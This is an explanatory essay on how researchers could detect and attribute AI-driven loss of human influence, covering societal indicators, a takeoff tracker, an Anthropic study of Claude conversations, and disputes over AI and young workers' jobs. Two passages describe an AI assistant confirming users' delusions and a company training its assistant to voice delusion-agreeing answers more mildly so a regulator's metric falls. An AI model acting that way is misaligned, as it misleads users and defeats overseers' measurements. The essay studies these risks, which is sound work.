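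Lasting limits in the hardest-hit states would count against the claim in the disempowerment hypothesis that losses only reinforce each other. Their absence would count less against Jedlička's account, because he concedes that events could follow the gradual path for an extended period before unrest suddenly breaks out. Unless he says how long that period could be, his account, like the hypothesis he criticises, sets no date by which its prediction should have come true.

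Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to slow the process, so they evidently think people could respond. Their hypothesis is easier to test as a forecast of what happens if the response stays weak. Jedlička can then accept the forecast and still doubt that the response will be weak.

### Where the climate analogy breaks down

Four differences limit how far AI researchers can copy climate scientists. Each rules out something climate scientists can do, and most also weaken a test.

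Climate scientists can use the physics of radiation and the conservation of carbon to work out what pattern to expect. AI risk researchers have no comparable law for predicting how much influence people lose when AI takes over a tenth of their work.

A researcher can still use a social theory to predict the direction and rough pattern of a change, and write the prediction down before looking at the data. As in fingerprinting, an imperfect pattern would make a real change easier to miss but would not in itself cause false alarms. She cannot check whether the effect is the right size without a quantitative theory, and the rates in the illustrations above are not derived from anything.

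**AI research has no control run.** Nobody can simulate a society without AI the way climate models simulate a world without human influence, so AI researchers have to estimate how much outcomes vary without AI from older records and from places that adopt AI late. This weakens tests for industries, states and countries, especially when researchers have to distinguish AI's effects from swings that last for decades.

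Researchers cannot directly test the final claim that the loss is global and permanent. If AI spreads everywhere, no unaffected country remains for comparison, and no period of observation is long enough to confirm that a loss is permanent. Researchers can test the steps that are supposed to lead to that loss, but they must argue for the rest.

**People respond to forecasts and measurements.** An IPCC report does not change how much infrared light carbon dioxide absorbs. But if the nurse pins her October forecast to the hospital noticeboard, some colleagues may take the bus, and the queue she predicted may never form. Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, companies that expect AI to replace their junior staff may stop hiring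 before AI can do the work.

Measurements have a similar problem. A government that wants a better score for responsiveness could pass many popular laws that change little.

A public forecast with no conditions attached cannot provide a clean test, because publishing it may help to cause the outcome or frighten people into preventing it. A conditional forecast can still be tested, though less sharply. For example, researchers could predict that the labour share will fall if governments pass no new limits on replacing workers, provided that they record any such limits separately. Some forecasters could also keep their predictions sealed until the forecast date, although people would still react to everyone else's.

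AI changes quickly compared with the time it takes to build a record of its effects. A molecule of carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light today exactly as it did in 1958, so the oldest points on the Keeling curve are still useful. But researchers can learn little about the effects of an AI system that runs a department by studying one that drafts letters. By the time they have measured the effects of one generation of AI, companies may be using another. Researchers would then have to show that the earlier estimate applies to the newer systems before relying on it.

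Rapid change can be detected sooner because its effect is large, but it rules out tests that need more years than the process allows. If people lost most of their influence within five years, as thezvi's reading of "gradual" might permit, the seven yearly values in the economic example would take too long to collect. Monthly figures would give an earlier warning, though each would add less information than an independent value, because neighbouring months share much of the same noise.

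## Indicators and baselines for AI's effects on society

The three test claims above mostly use invented starting values. To test such claims, researchers need measured values, preferably from records long enough to show how much each quantity varied before generative AI became common at the end of 2022. They already have such records for some quantities and could start measuring others this year. A few still lack a workable definition.

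### Which measures are ready

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. The table lists their proposals, but they did not sort them into these columns.

| | Record from before generative AI | Could start now | Needs a clearer definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; wealth in industries that use a lot of AI compared with those that rely on people | Money that AI systems spend without supervision | AI's share of GDP; share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes |
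| Culture | | Share of popular content that people mostly made; number of people in personal relationships with AI; tests of how well AI can persuade and move people; monitoring of AI's influence on its users | Depth of those relationships; changes in how culture spreads |
| Politics | Complexity of laws; how far democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | |

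They also suggest studying how AI takes part in lobbying, and they want early warnings that a loss of influence in one system is causing losses in another. Nobody has yet specified what data would count as such a warning.

A measure can have a long record without being useful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Old laws survive, so researchers could count their words and cross-references going back decades. But AI could either make laws longer or help officials write them in plain language. People can also understand a law without having had any say in it.

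The share of popular content made by AI has a different advantage as an indicator. Researchers know its baseline without having measured it, because the true figure was close to zero before generative AI. They still need to know how often their detection software flags human writing as AI-written, which they can measure by running it on old articles. If it flags 2% of newspaper articles from 2015, a result of 3% today is mostly false alarms. This check becomes less reliable over time, because people may pick up phrases from AI.

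AI's share of GDP is harder to define. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But spending on AI can be a poor measure of how much work it does. Suppose a law firm charges $2,000 for a contract that used to take a lawyer ten hours, and AI now does nine hours' worth of that work for $10. AI accounts for 0.5% of the price but 90% of the work. If AI then becomes cheaper, its share of the price falls even though it does the same work.

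Counting the decisions made by AI raises a similar problem. If AI reduces 200 job applicants to five and a manager picks one, a researcher could credit the decision to the manager, who signed the contract, or to the AI, which rejected 195 applicants. Either rule could work, but two surveys that used different rules could not be compared.

When money is short, researchers should first collect data that nobody can reconstruct later, such as survey answers about how much people trust their doctors in 2026. Laws and newspapers from 2026 will still be available in 2036, so collecting them can wait.

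### The Takeoff Tracker

The closest existing counterpart to a climate detection test is the Transformation Tracker (formerly the Takeoff Tracker), described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The lab looks for signs of explosive economic growth driven by AI, in which output no longer depends on how much people can work. Such growth is not the same as disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues also expect income to shift from workers to machines and their owners.

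The lab started with a list of six indicators by the economist William Nordhaus, kept three of them and added nine. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because theory does not clearly predict whether the ratio should rise or fall, so a change in either direction couldn't count for or against the theory. The ratio might rise at first, if machines multiply before they produce much, and then fall as they become far more productive.

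The test has five steps:

1. Convert each indicator so that a rise points towards takeoff. For a share, the lab uses the logarithm of share / (1 − share), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. Fit a straight-line trend with correlated noise to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997.
3. Simulate many artificial histories from this fit, then repeat the fit on each of them. The differences between the results show how uncertain the original fit is.
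4. From each new fit, simulate values after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
5. Average the real data over a year, do the same with the simulated data, and see where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

A real value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as "strong" evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th as "mild". A value at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory", and anything else is "neutral".

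The simulated histories serve the same purpose as a climate model's control runs. But they are based on only about 23 years of data, so they may understate swings that last for decades, a problem climate scientists also had with short records.

These are the grades from 1 July 2026:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
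| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour of work, in overall efficiency and in energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. In June, it graded two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral. In July, it changed only the grade for real interest rates, from neutral to mild, though it still described them as elevated but not clearly outside the historical range.

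### How much the grades prove

By design, each indicator has about a 5% chance of a strong grade if nothing has changed since the baseline. If the 12 were independent, the probability that at least two would be strong is

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ = 0.12

Two strong grades would therefore appear by chance about one time in eight. Six grades of mild or better, as in July, would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

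But the indicators are not independent. Output and output per hour rise and fall together, and electricity is part of total energy use. If the 12 indicators were six pairs whose members always moved together, the probability of at least two strong grades would rise to 26%, and the probability of at least six grades of mild or better would rise to 10%. The lab could calculate the correct probabilities by simulating all 12 indicators jointly, with their correlations. Optimal fingerprinting uses a covariance matrix for the same purpose.

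The flat trend assumed after 2010 is a more serious problem for detecting an effect of AI. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point. By 2026, the old trend alone would put the share 3.2 points above its 2010 level. A strong grade requires a rise of only about 1.6 points (ignoring uncertainty in the fit), so the share would get a strong grade about 94% of the time even if AI had no effect.

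Both strong grades look like examples of this. The lab comments that each series "continues its historical upward trend without signs of abatement". The test could also make the opposite error and miss a large effect. If the share had been falling by 0.2 points a year, AI would have to raise it by almost 5 points to earn a strong grade.

The lab deliberately chose the flat trend so that the persistence of an old trend would count as evidence. This makes sense if the question is how close the economy is to takeoff, since AI might complete a shift towards capital that began decades ago. But researchers who want to know whether AI has changed anything need to include the old trend in the baseline. For each indicator, the lab could publish a second grade that compares the data with a continuation of the earlier trend.

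Neutral grades are also hard to interpret. The lab states which way each indicator should move but not how fast, so nobody can calculate how likely the test was to miss the early stages of a real takeoff. A future upgrade for productivity would not by itself point to AI. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

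The tracker also affects the economic claim in the previous section, which assumed a labour share of 60% with no earlier trend. If all income goes to either labour or capital, a rising capital share means a falling labour share. Kulveit and colleagues can still be right that the labour share has been stable for a century, because a drift of a few points is small next to 60%. But if the share was already falling by 0.2 points a year, 1.2 points of the 6-point fall that the claim predicts by 2032 would have nothing to do with AI.

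### What one company's conversations show

Economic statistics can't show whether people are handing their judgement over to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him creates severe potential for "reality distortion", whether or not he then believes it more firmly.

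The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, three for kinds of disempowerment and four for warning signs such as emotional attachment to the AI. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations.

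Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted, or something similar, in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures lower limits, since someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the AI.

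With so large a sample, chance would change the 0.076% by only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Mistakes by the AI model that rated the conversations could matter far more. To check the model, one person made 350 ratings of English-language conversations on the same scales. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's, but this is a generous standard because it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate".

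Such mistakes matter especially when the events being counted are rare. Suppose the true rate of severe cases were 0.05%, and the model found 90% of them but also wrongly labelled 3 in every 10,000 other conversations as severe. The measured rate would be 0.075%, almost exactly the published figure, and 40% of the cases counted would be false. A check with 350 ratings is far too small to reveal an error rate of 3 in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

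Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so to measure a trend over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The same AI model assessed conversations from every month in the same way, so a change in measurement can't explain the rise.

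A change in who gives feedback could explain the rise, however. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about basic mistakes and 50 have potential for disempowerment. If a better model reduces the complaints to 200 and everything else stays the same, the share with potential for disempowerment rises from 5% to about 7%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, along with users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. They doubt that Anthropic's release of new models in May 2025 caused the rise by itself, because the rise took several months. They detected a change in the feedback data but did not show that people in general became less empowered.

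They also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up from users more often than average. A survey of user satisfaction could therefore miss the problem, or even make it look like an improvement.

Conversations from one company leave out a great deal:

- Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but that assumes the rate for Claude applies to it.
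- The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a person was becoming more dependent over months.
- There was no comparison group. A man who asks Claude whether his wife is a narcissist might otherwise have asked a friend who would have agreed with him just as readily.
- People can lose influence over their government even if every conversation they have with AI is helpful. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind they measured.

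The study's prompts and rating scales are public, so other companies could repeat it. If several did so every year on the same scales, researchers would learn whether Claude is typical. They would still have to follow the same users over months to find out whether people are becoming more dependent on AI.

### When the question changes

AI use, the equivalent of carbon dioxide emissions, ought to be easier to measure than AI's effects. The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI. In late 2025, about 10% said they used it to produce goods or services. The bureau then introduced a broader question about using AI in any part of the business, and about 18% said yes. Joining the two sets of answers into one series would make AI use appear to nearly double in a short time.

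Such a break can mislead people long afterwards. *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) reports that one in five American companies now uses AI in at least one part of the business. If that figure comes from the broader question, as the wording suggests, use has risen slightly from 18%. A reader who compared it with the old 10% would think use had doubled in less than a year.

To link the two series, the bureau could ask one random group of companies the old question and another the new question at the same time. If 5,000 companies answered each version and the results were again 10% and 18%, the difference of 8 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.7 points. Real growth in AI use could not explain the difference, because both groups would have answered in the same weeks. Keeling did much the same when he kept his old reference gases and compared them with the new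 ones.

A single overlap is not enough to convert the whole series, though. Suppose 4% of companies said yes to the old question in an earlier year. Adding 8 points gives an estimate of 12% on the new question, while multiplying by 1.8 gives 7%. The bureau could find out which rule works better by repeating the comparison after AI use has grown. If the old question then gave 15% and the new one 27%, multiplying would fit exactly and adding would be 4 points too low.

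Even when asked consistently, a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much a company uses AI. A company where one person asks a chatbot for slogans counts the same as one where AI answers every customer, and Carollo and colleagues report that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Surveys of individuals also leave the trend unclear. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) collects several of them and finds that AI use has generally risen, but that some recent surveys show it falling at work. If researchers don't know whether AI use is growing, they can't check whether its effects are growing with it.

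### Surveys of trust, and a planned index

Nobody can reconstruct people's opinions later. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey of people in many countries, repeated every two months, that covers how AI is spreading, how much people trust it and how they expect it to affect their lives. Some questions are about riskier uses, such as employers expecting staff to use AI, people asking it for personal advice, and AI acting without human oversight.

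In the first results, people ranked AI chatbots second only to their family doctor when asked whom they trusted to act in their best interest. Chatbots came ahead of faith leaders, civil servants and elected representatives. People also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them. Even those who thought they would probably lose their jobs mostly expected AI to improve the cost of living and give them more free time.

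Trust in AI matters for disempowerment because people who trust a chatbot more than their representatives may be willing to let it take over more of government. Jackson doesn't give the sample size, and a single round of answers can't show a trend. The survey also began after chatbots were already popular. Researchers can use older polls as a baseline for trust in politicians if the questions are similar enough, but they have no such baseline for trust in chatbots.

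Questions about what people notice need particular care, because news coverage can change the answers. The survey asks whether respondents know anyone who has lost a job to automation. If newspapers start to blame AI for more layoffs, more people will say yes, even if the number of jobs lost to AI has not changed. The answers are still useful as a measure of what people believe, which may determine how they vote.

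Some researchers want to combine indicators of disempowerment into one number. Wilbin mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index in a summary of an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The index is meant to "operationalise and track how much agency humans are actually losing over time". Wilbin doesn't explain in the summary which indicators the index would include or how much weight each would have.

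The weights would matter a great deal. If an index gave equal weight to the economy, culture and politics, gains of 15 points in each of the first two would cancel out a fall of 30 points in political influence. Hasselmann's method for choosing weights requires a predicted pattern of change and an estimate of the noise, and nobody has either for disempowerment. Until someone does, the people who run the index should publish every component separately. They would also have to decide how low the index could fall before people should worry, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question.

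### Who should keep the records

National statistics offices are the natural choice for keeping long records because they have survived many changes of government, and some can legally require companies to answer their surveys. But as the Census example shows, they also change their questions, and their budgets depend on politicians.

Universities can start faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI indicators on 10 June 2026 and makes them freely available. But its employment figures depend on the continued cooperation of ADP, a private payroll company. A university project can also end when it loses its funding or its director, which nearly happened to the Keeling curve several times.

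Only AI companies have the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. These companies have an interest in good results and could stop publishing if the results turned bad. Each company could keep a small random sample of conversations for longer, with users' consent, and let outside researchers rate it. Longer storage would carry a privacy risk, so the sample should be no larger than the test requires.

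It would be better to have two independent groups measure each important indicator than one. The Scripps and NOAA programmes on Mauna Loa check each other's instruments, and competing teams found the errors in the satellite temperature record. Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose don't yet have two groups tracking them independently. The groups should also use different sources, because two groups that bought their data from the same payroll company would share its mistakes.

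### When an indicator becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and made the car run more cleanly during them. The article is about tests of AI models, but indicators of AI's effects on society would face the same pressure.

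Suppose a regulator fined AI companies whenever more than 0.05% of their conversations had severe potential for reality distortion. A company could train its assistant to avoid emphatic phrases like "100% certain" and to agree with delusions in milder language. The rate would fall, but users might be just as misled. Companies could also manipulate the labour share. If a government taxed companies whose labour share fell, a company could reclassify some of its profits as salaries for the owners.

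The article recommends several measures that limit one another, along with independent evaluators with different incentives. The regulator in this example could interview a random sample of users each year as well as rate conversations. If the official rate kept falling while just as many users reported that the AI had misled them, the regulator would know that companies had learned to pass the test.

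Another recommendation is that measures should expire unless evaluators confirm that they still work. This helps prevent manipulation, but replacing an indicator every few years would break the long record needed for detection. Both aims can be met if the indicator expires only as a target. The regulator could stop basing fines on the old rate and switch to a new one, while researchers continue to collect both. The overlap would let researchers link the two series, and the old rate might become informative again once companies no longer gained anything by manipulating it.

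## Attributing a social change to AI

When an indicator changes, researchers still have to find out whether AI caused the change. They have done this most convincingly for changes in the vocabulary of medical research papers. Several teams with good data disagree about whether AI is taking jobs from young people, a question that matters more to most people.

### The words that came with ChatGPT

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 to find out how many researchers were writing with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They adapted their method from Covid studies that compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

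For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year, drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022, and extended it to 2024 as the counterfactual. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could already have affected it. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

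Words also go in and out of fashion for reasons unrelated to AI, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013 to 2023 as a kind of control run. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than 1 percentage point. During the pandemic, some exceeded it by up to 6 points, so a large excess alone would not show that AI was the cause.

The type of word helps identify the cause. The excess words of the pandemic were nearly all content words, such as "remdesivir" and "respiratory", whereas those of 2024 were nearly all style words, and two-thirds of these 379 style words were verbs. A new disease gives researchers new things to write about, but it doesn't explain why they would start using verbs like "delve" more often.

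The excess also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that AI altered. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and AI caused the excess, then at least 5.2% of abstracts went through an LLM. The true figure is higher, because AI often edits an abstract without adding that word. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a list of ten common words gave 13.4. The lists share no words, so their agreement is reassuring. The average, 13.5%, is about twice the excess that four Covid words produced in 2021.

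Two members of the group, working with a new co-author, have since improved the method. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that the observed share of texts containing a word is a mixture:

observed share = (1 − β) × human share + β × AI share

Here β is the proportion of texts that went through an LLM, and the other two shares are how often the word appears in texts written without and with one. Nobody knows the AI share, but it can't be more than 1, so

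β ≥ (observed share − human share) / (1 − human share)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. The old method takes the difference, 17%, as the minimum share of abstracts edited with AI. But a third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so AI could have added it only to the other two-thirds, which raises the minimum to 0.17/0.67, or 25%. With a list of words so common that nearly every AI-edited abstract contains at least one, the minimum comes close to the true share.

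Applying this method to 1.2 million open-access papers gives an estimate that 31% of abstracts were written with AI in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. The December estimate is 89% for full papers, where AI may have been used in any part of the text.

The 2025 figures depend on extending the 2018–2022 trend for three more years, and such a projection becomes less reliable the further it extends. People may also pick up words from AI in their own writing, or avoid words that make them look like AI users. Holzwarth and colleagues think that both effects are small and slow, but word counts alone can't confirm this. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing. The survey roughly agrees with the word counts, which is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses.

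The change can be attributed to chatbots because it was sudden, their release date is known, and no other explanation accounts for so many style words becoming more common together. Anyone can also ask a chatbot to write an abstract and check whether it uses those words.

However, the studies don't show how much influence researchers have lost. A scientist who asks AI to correct her English counts the same as one who lets it decide what her results mean. In passages of equal length, AI use was 68% in the Discussion, where authors interpret their findings, and 32% in the Methods. AI may be shaping conclusions, or the Discussion may just have more prose to polish. Language help probably explains much of the total, since the 2025 estimate was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the UK. But native speakers may also be better at deleting the telltale words. Like the Keeling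 curve, these figures track the spread of a possible cause. To measure its effect on science, researchers could give the same data to scientists with and without AI and compare their conclusions.

### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP to look for an effect of AI on jobs. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by *AI exposure*, a rating of how far LLMs could do or speed up the tasks in each job. The ratings don't use employment figures, so the groups weren't chosen to fit the changes in employment.

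Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% below what it would be had it kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. If companies needed less software, programmers in their forties should have suffered too. The shortfall came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI.

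Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them. They also found a much smaller gap in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data and by 2.2 points in the survey, with an interval that included zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional services, information and finance, and differed most for education, health and public administration. A 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. Even so, the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country.

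Government records support the direction of the result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found lower employment and less hiring of young people in more exposed industries across most of the economy. But some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

### Remote work as a rival cause

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. New employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone works from home. This makes an experienced worker a better choice, even if AI can do none of the junior's work.

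Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In each country, the junior share of new hires has fallen roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune (2026). They asked which occupations had the largest falls.

AI exposure looked like a strong cause when considered alone. By 2025, the junior share had fallen about 5 points more in occupations with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) than in those with low exposure (one below). Suitability for remote work alone gave about the same result. In a regression that included both, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

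They also matched firms and regions with similar occupations, then compared those that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with the others. The ones with more remote jobs went on to hire a smaller share of juniors. This is stronger evidence than a rating of which jobs people could do from home, because it is based on what employers did. But employers choose whether to offer remote work, and those that did may have differed in ways the matching missed. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

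### Different outcomes under the same headline

These studies measure different things, though they are often reported as answers to one question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler mainly measure the junior share of new hires. If a company that hired 40 juniors and 60 seniors now hires 30 and 45, it has cut junior hiring by a quarter, but the junior share is still 40%. If it instead hires 40 juniors and 80 seniors, the share falls to 33% even though it hired as many juniors as before.

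Unemployment is different again. Wu reported in September 2026 that unemployment among recent graduates had not spiked. That does not contradict the 19% gap. In the ADP data, about 57% of young workers were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. For every 1,000 young workers, that gives:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 570 | 507 |
| Less exposed jobs | 430 | 473 |
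| Total | 1,000 | 980 |

Total employment fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. If the number of young people who wanted work stayed the same, their unemployment rate would rise by about 2 points, and by less if some went back to university. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a warehouse counts as employed, so unemployment figures would not reflect her setback.

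The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. That rise is good evidence that something else has hurt young workers in general, but weaker evidence about the gap between more and less exposed jobs, which could have opened at the same time for another reason.

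The difference in outcomes doesn't fully explain the dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, using the junior share of new hires in the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline after they accounted for remote work. The remaining disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles, or from the definition of a junior, which one team based on age and the other on the role and the worker's history.

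### What AI's fingerprint would look like

To separate the causes, researchers need a different prediction for each cause. This table gives rough predictions for young people's jobs, which aren't derived from a tested theory.

| | AI replaces junior work | Remote work makes juniors harder to train | Higher interest rates | An earlier trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Tasks that AI can complete, including in jobs done on site | Jobs that people can do at home, including those AI can't do | Industries that depend on borrowing | Those already declining before 2022 |
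| Ages | Mostly the young | Mostly the young | New hires of all ages | As before |
| Firms | Those that give AI this work | Those that stayed remote | Those with large debts | No new pattern |
| Dates | After adoption, growing as AI improves | After the move to remote work, slowing as managers adapt | From March 2022, easing as rates fall | No break |

Age doesn't help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because both should hurt the young most, but occupation does. According to the classification that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, receptionists, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks have high AI exposure but mostly can't work from home, while family therapists and lawyers can work from home but have fairly low exposure. The team found that young people's employment grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, both among occupations suited to remote work and among the rest. This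 is evidence against remote work being the only cause. However, few occupations separate the two causes as clearly as these examples, and only two of those suited to remote work were in the least exposed fifth.

How people use AI gives a better clue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on whether people using Claude for a job's tasks mostly handed the work over or mostly got help doing it themselves. In a regression that included both kinds of use and the total amount, only handing work over predicted lower employment among the youngest workers, about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase. Remote work and interest rates don't obviously explain this difference. But Anthropic collected the data after the decline had begun, so companies that were already short of junior workers might have handed more work to AI.

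Interest rates don't explain the pattern well. Construction jobs are sensitive to rates but have little AI exposure, and allowing for rate sensitivity barely changed the result. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office jobs.

The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Employ America reports that even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. AI can't have started the decline, though it could have added to it later.

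The ADP data also show an earlier trend. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, relative to the least exposed jobs, and then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 came after relative employment had returned to normal in late 2022, so that return can't explain them.

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues widened the range of possible start dates for AI's effects to 2022–2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). The wider range is reasonable given how slowly firms adopted AI, but a prediction that allows any start date within two years is easier to match by chance. Researchers could use adoption surveys to set a start date for each industry before looking at employment.

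*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) calculates each university subject's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates used to take. At least in the earlier classes, students chose their subjects before they could react to ChatGPT, so the measure does not depend on who later decided to avoid exposed jobs.

The fingerprints may also depend on each other. Deming suggests that remote work prepared junior office jobs for AI by breaking them into routine tasks that a machine could read. If so, some jobs disappeared only because both changes happened, just as part of the nurse's delay required both the estate and the traffic lights. There would be no single correct percentage of those losses to attribute to AI.

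### When two causes overlap

Lambert and Schindler report a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work. An invented example with a correlation of 0.8 shows how much this matters.

Suppose a study that considers only AI exposure finds that employment is 9% lower for each standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of 3 points, which is a three-sigma result. If remote work had caused the whole decline, at 9% per standard deviation of remote-work exposure, and the two exposures had a correlation of 0.8, the study would still have found an apparent AI effect of 0.8 × 9, or 7.2%. The analyst therefore has to include both exposures.

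Once she does, only the differences in AI exposure that don't go along with remote work can tell her about AI. They make up 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the variance, so the standard error is multiplied by

1 / √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67

The standard error rises from 3 percentage points to 5. If the estimate stays at a 9% loss, the result falls from 3 sigma to 1.8. The 95% interval then runs from a 19% loss to a 1% gain, which includes both zero and a loss twice as large as the estimate.

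To get back to three sigma, she would need about 2.8 times as many independent occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already used about 600 for the youngest workers, and she can't create more. She can still estimate the combined effect of the two causes. The estimated effect of raising both by one standard deviation has a standard error of only 3.2 points. Climate scientists likewise know the combined effect of greenhouse gases and particle pollution better than the effect of either one.

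Errors in measuring AI exposure can also make a regression attribute part of AI's effect to remote work. Suppose AI lowers employment by 10% per standard deviation of exposure and remote work has no effect, but the ratings of AI exposure contain random errors with a standard deviation 0.6 times that of the true values. The regression will then estimate that AI lowers employment by 5% and remote work by 4%, because remote work is correlated with the part of true AI exposure that the ratings miss. Lambert and Schindler tested this explanation with simulations and found that the errors in measuring AI exposure would have to be implausibly large to produce their results.

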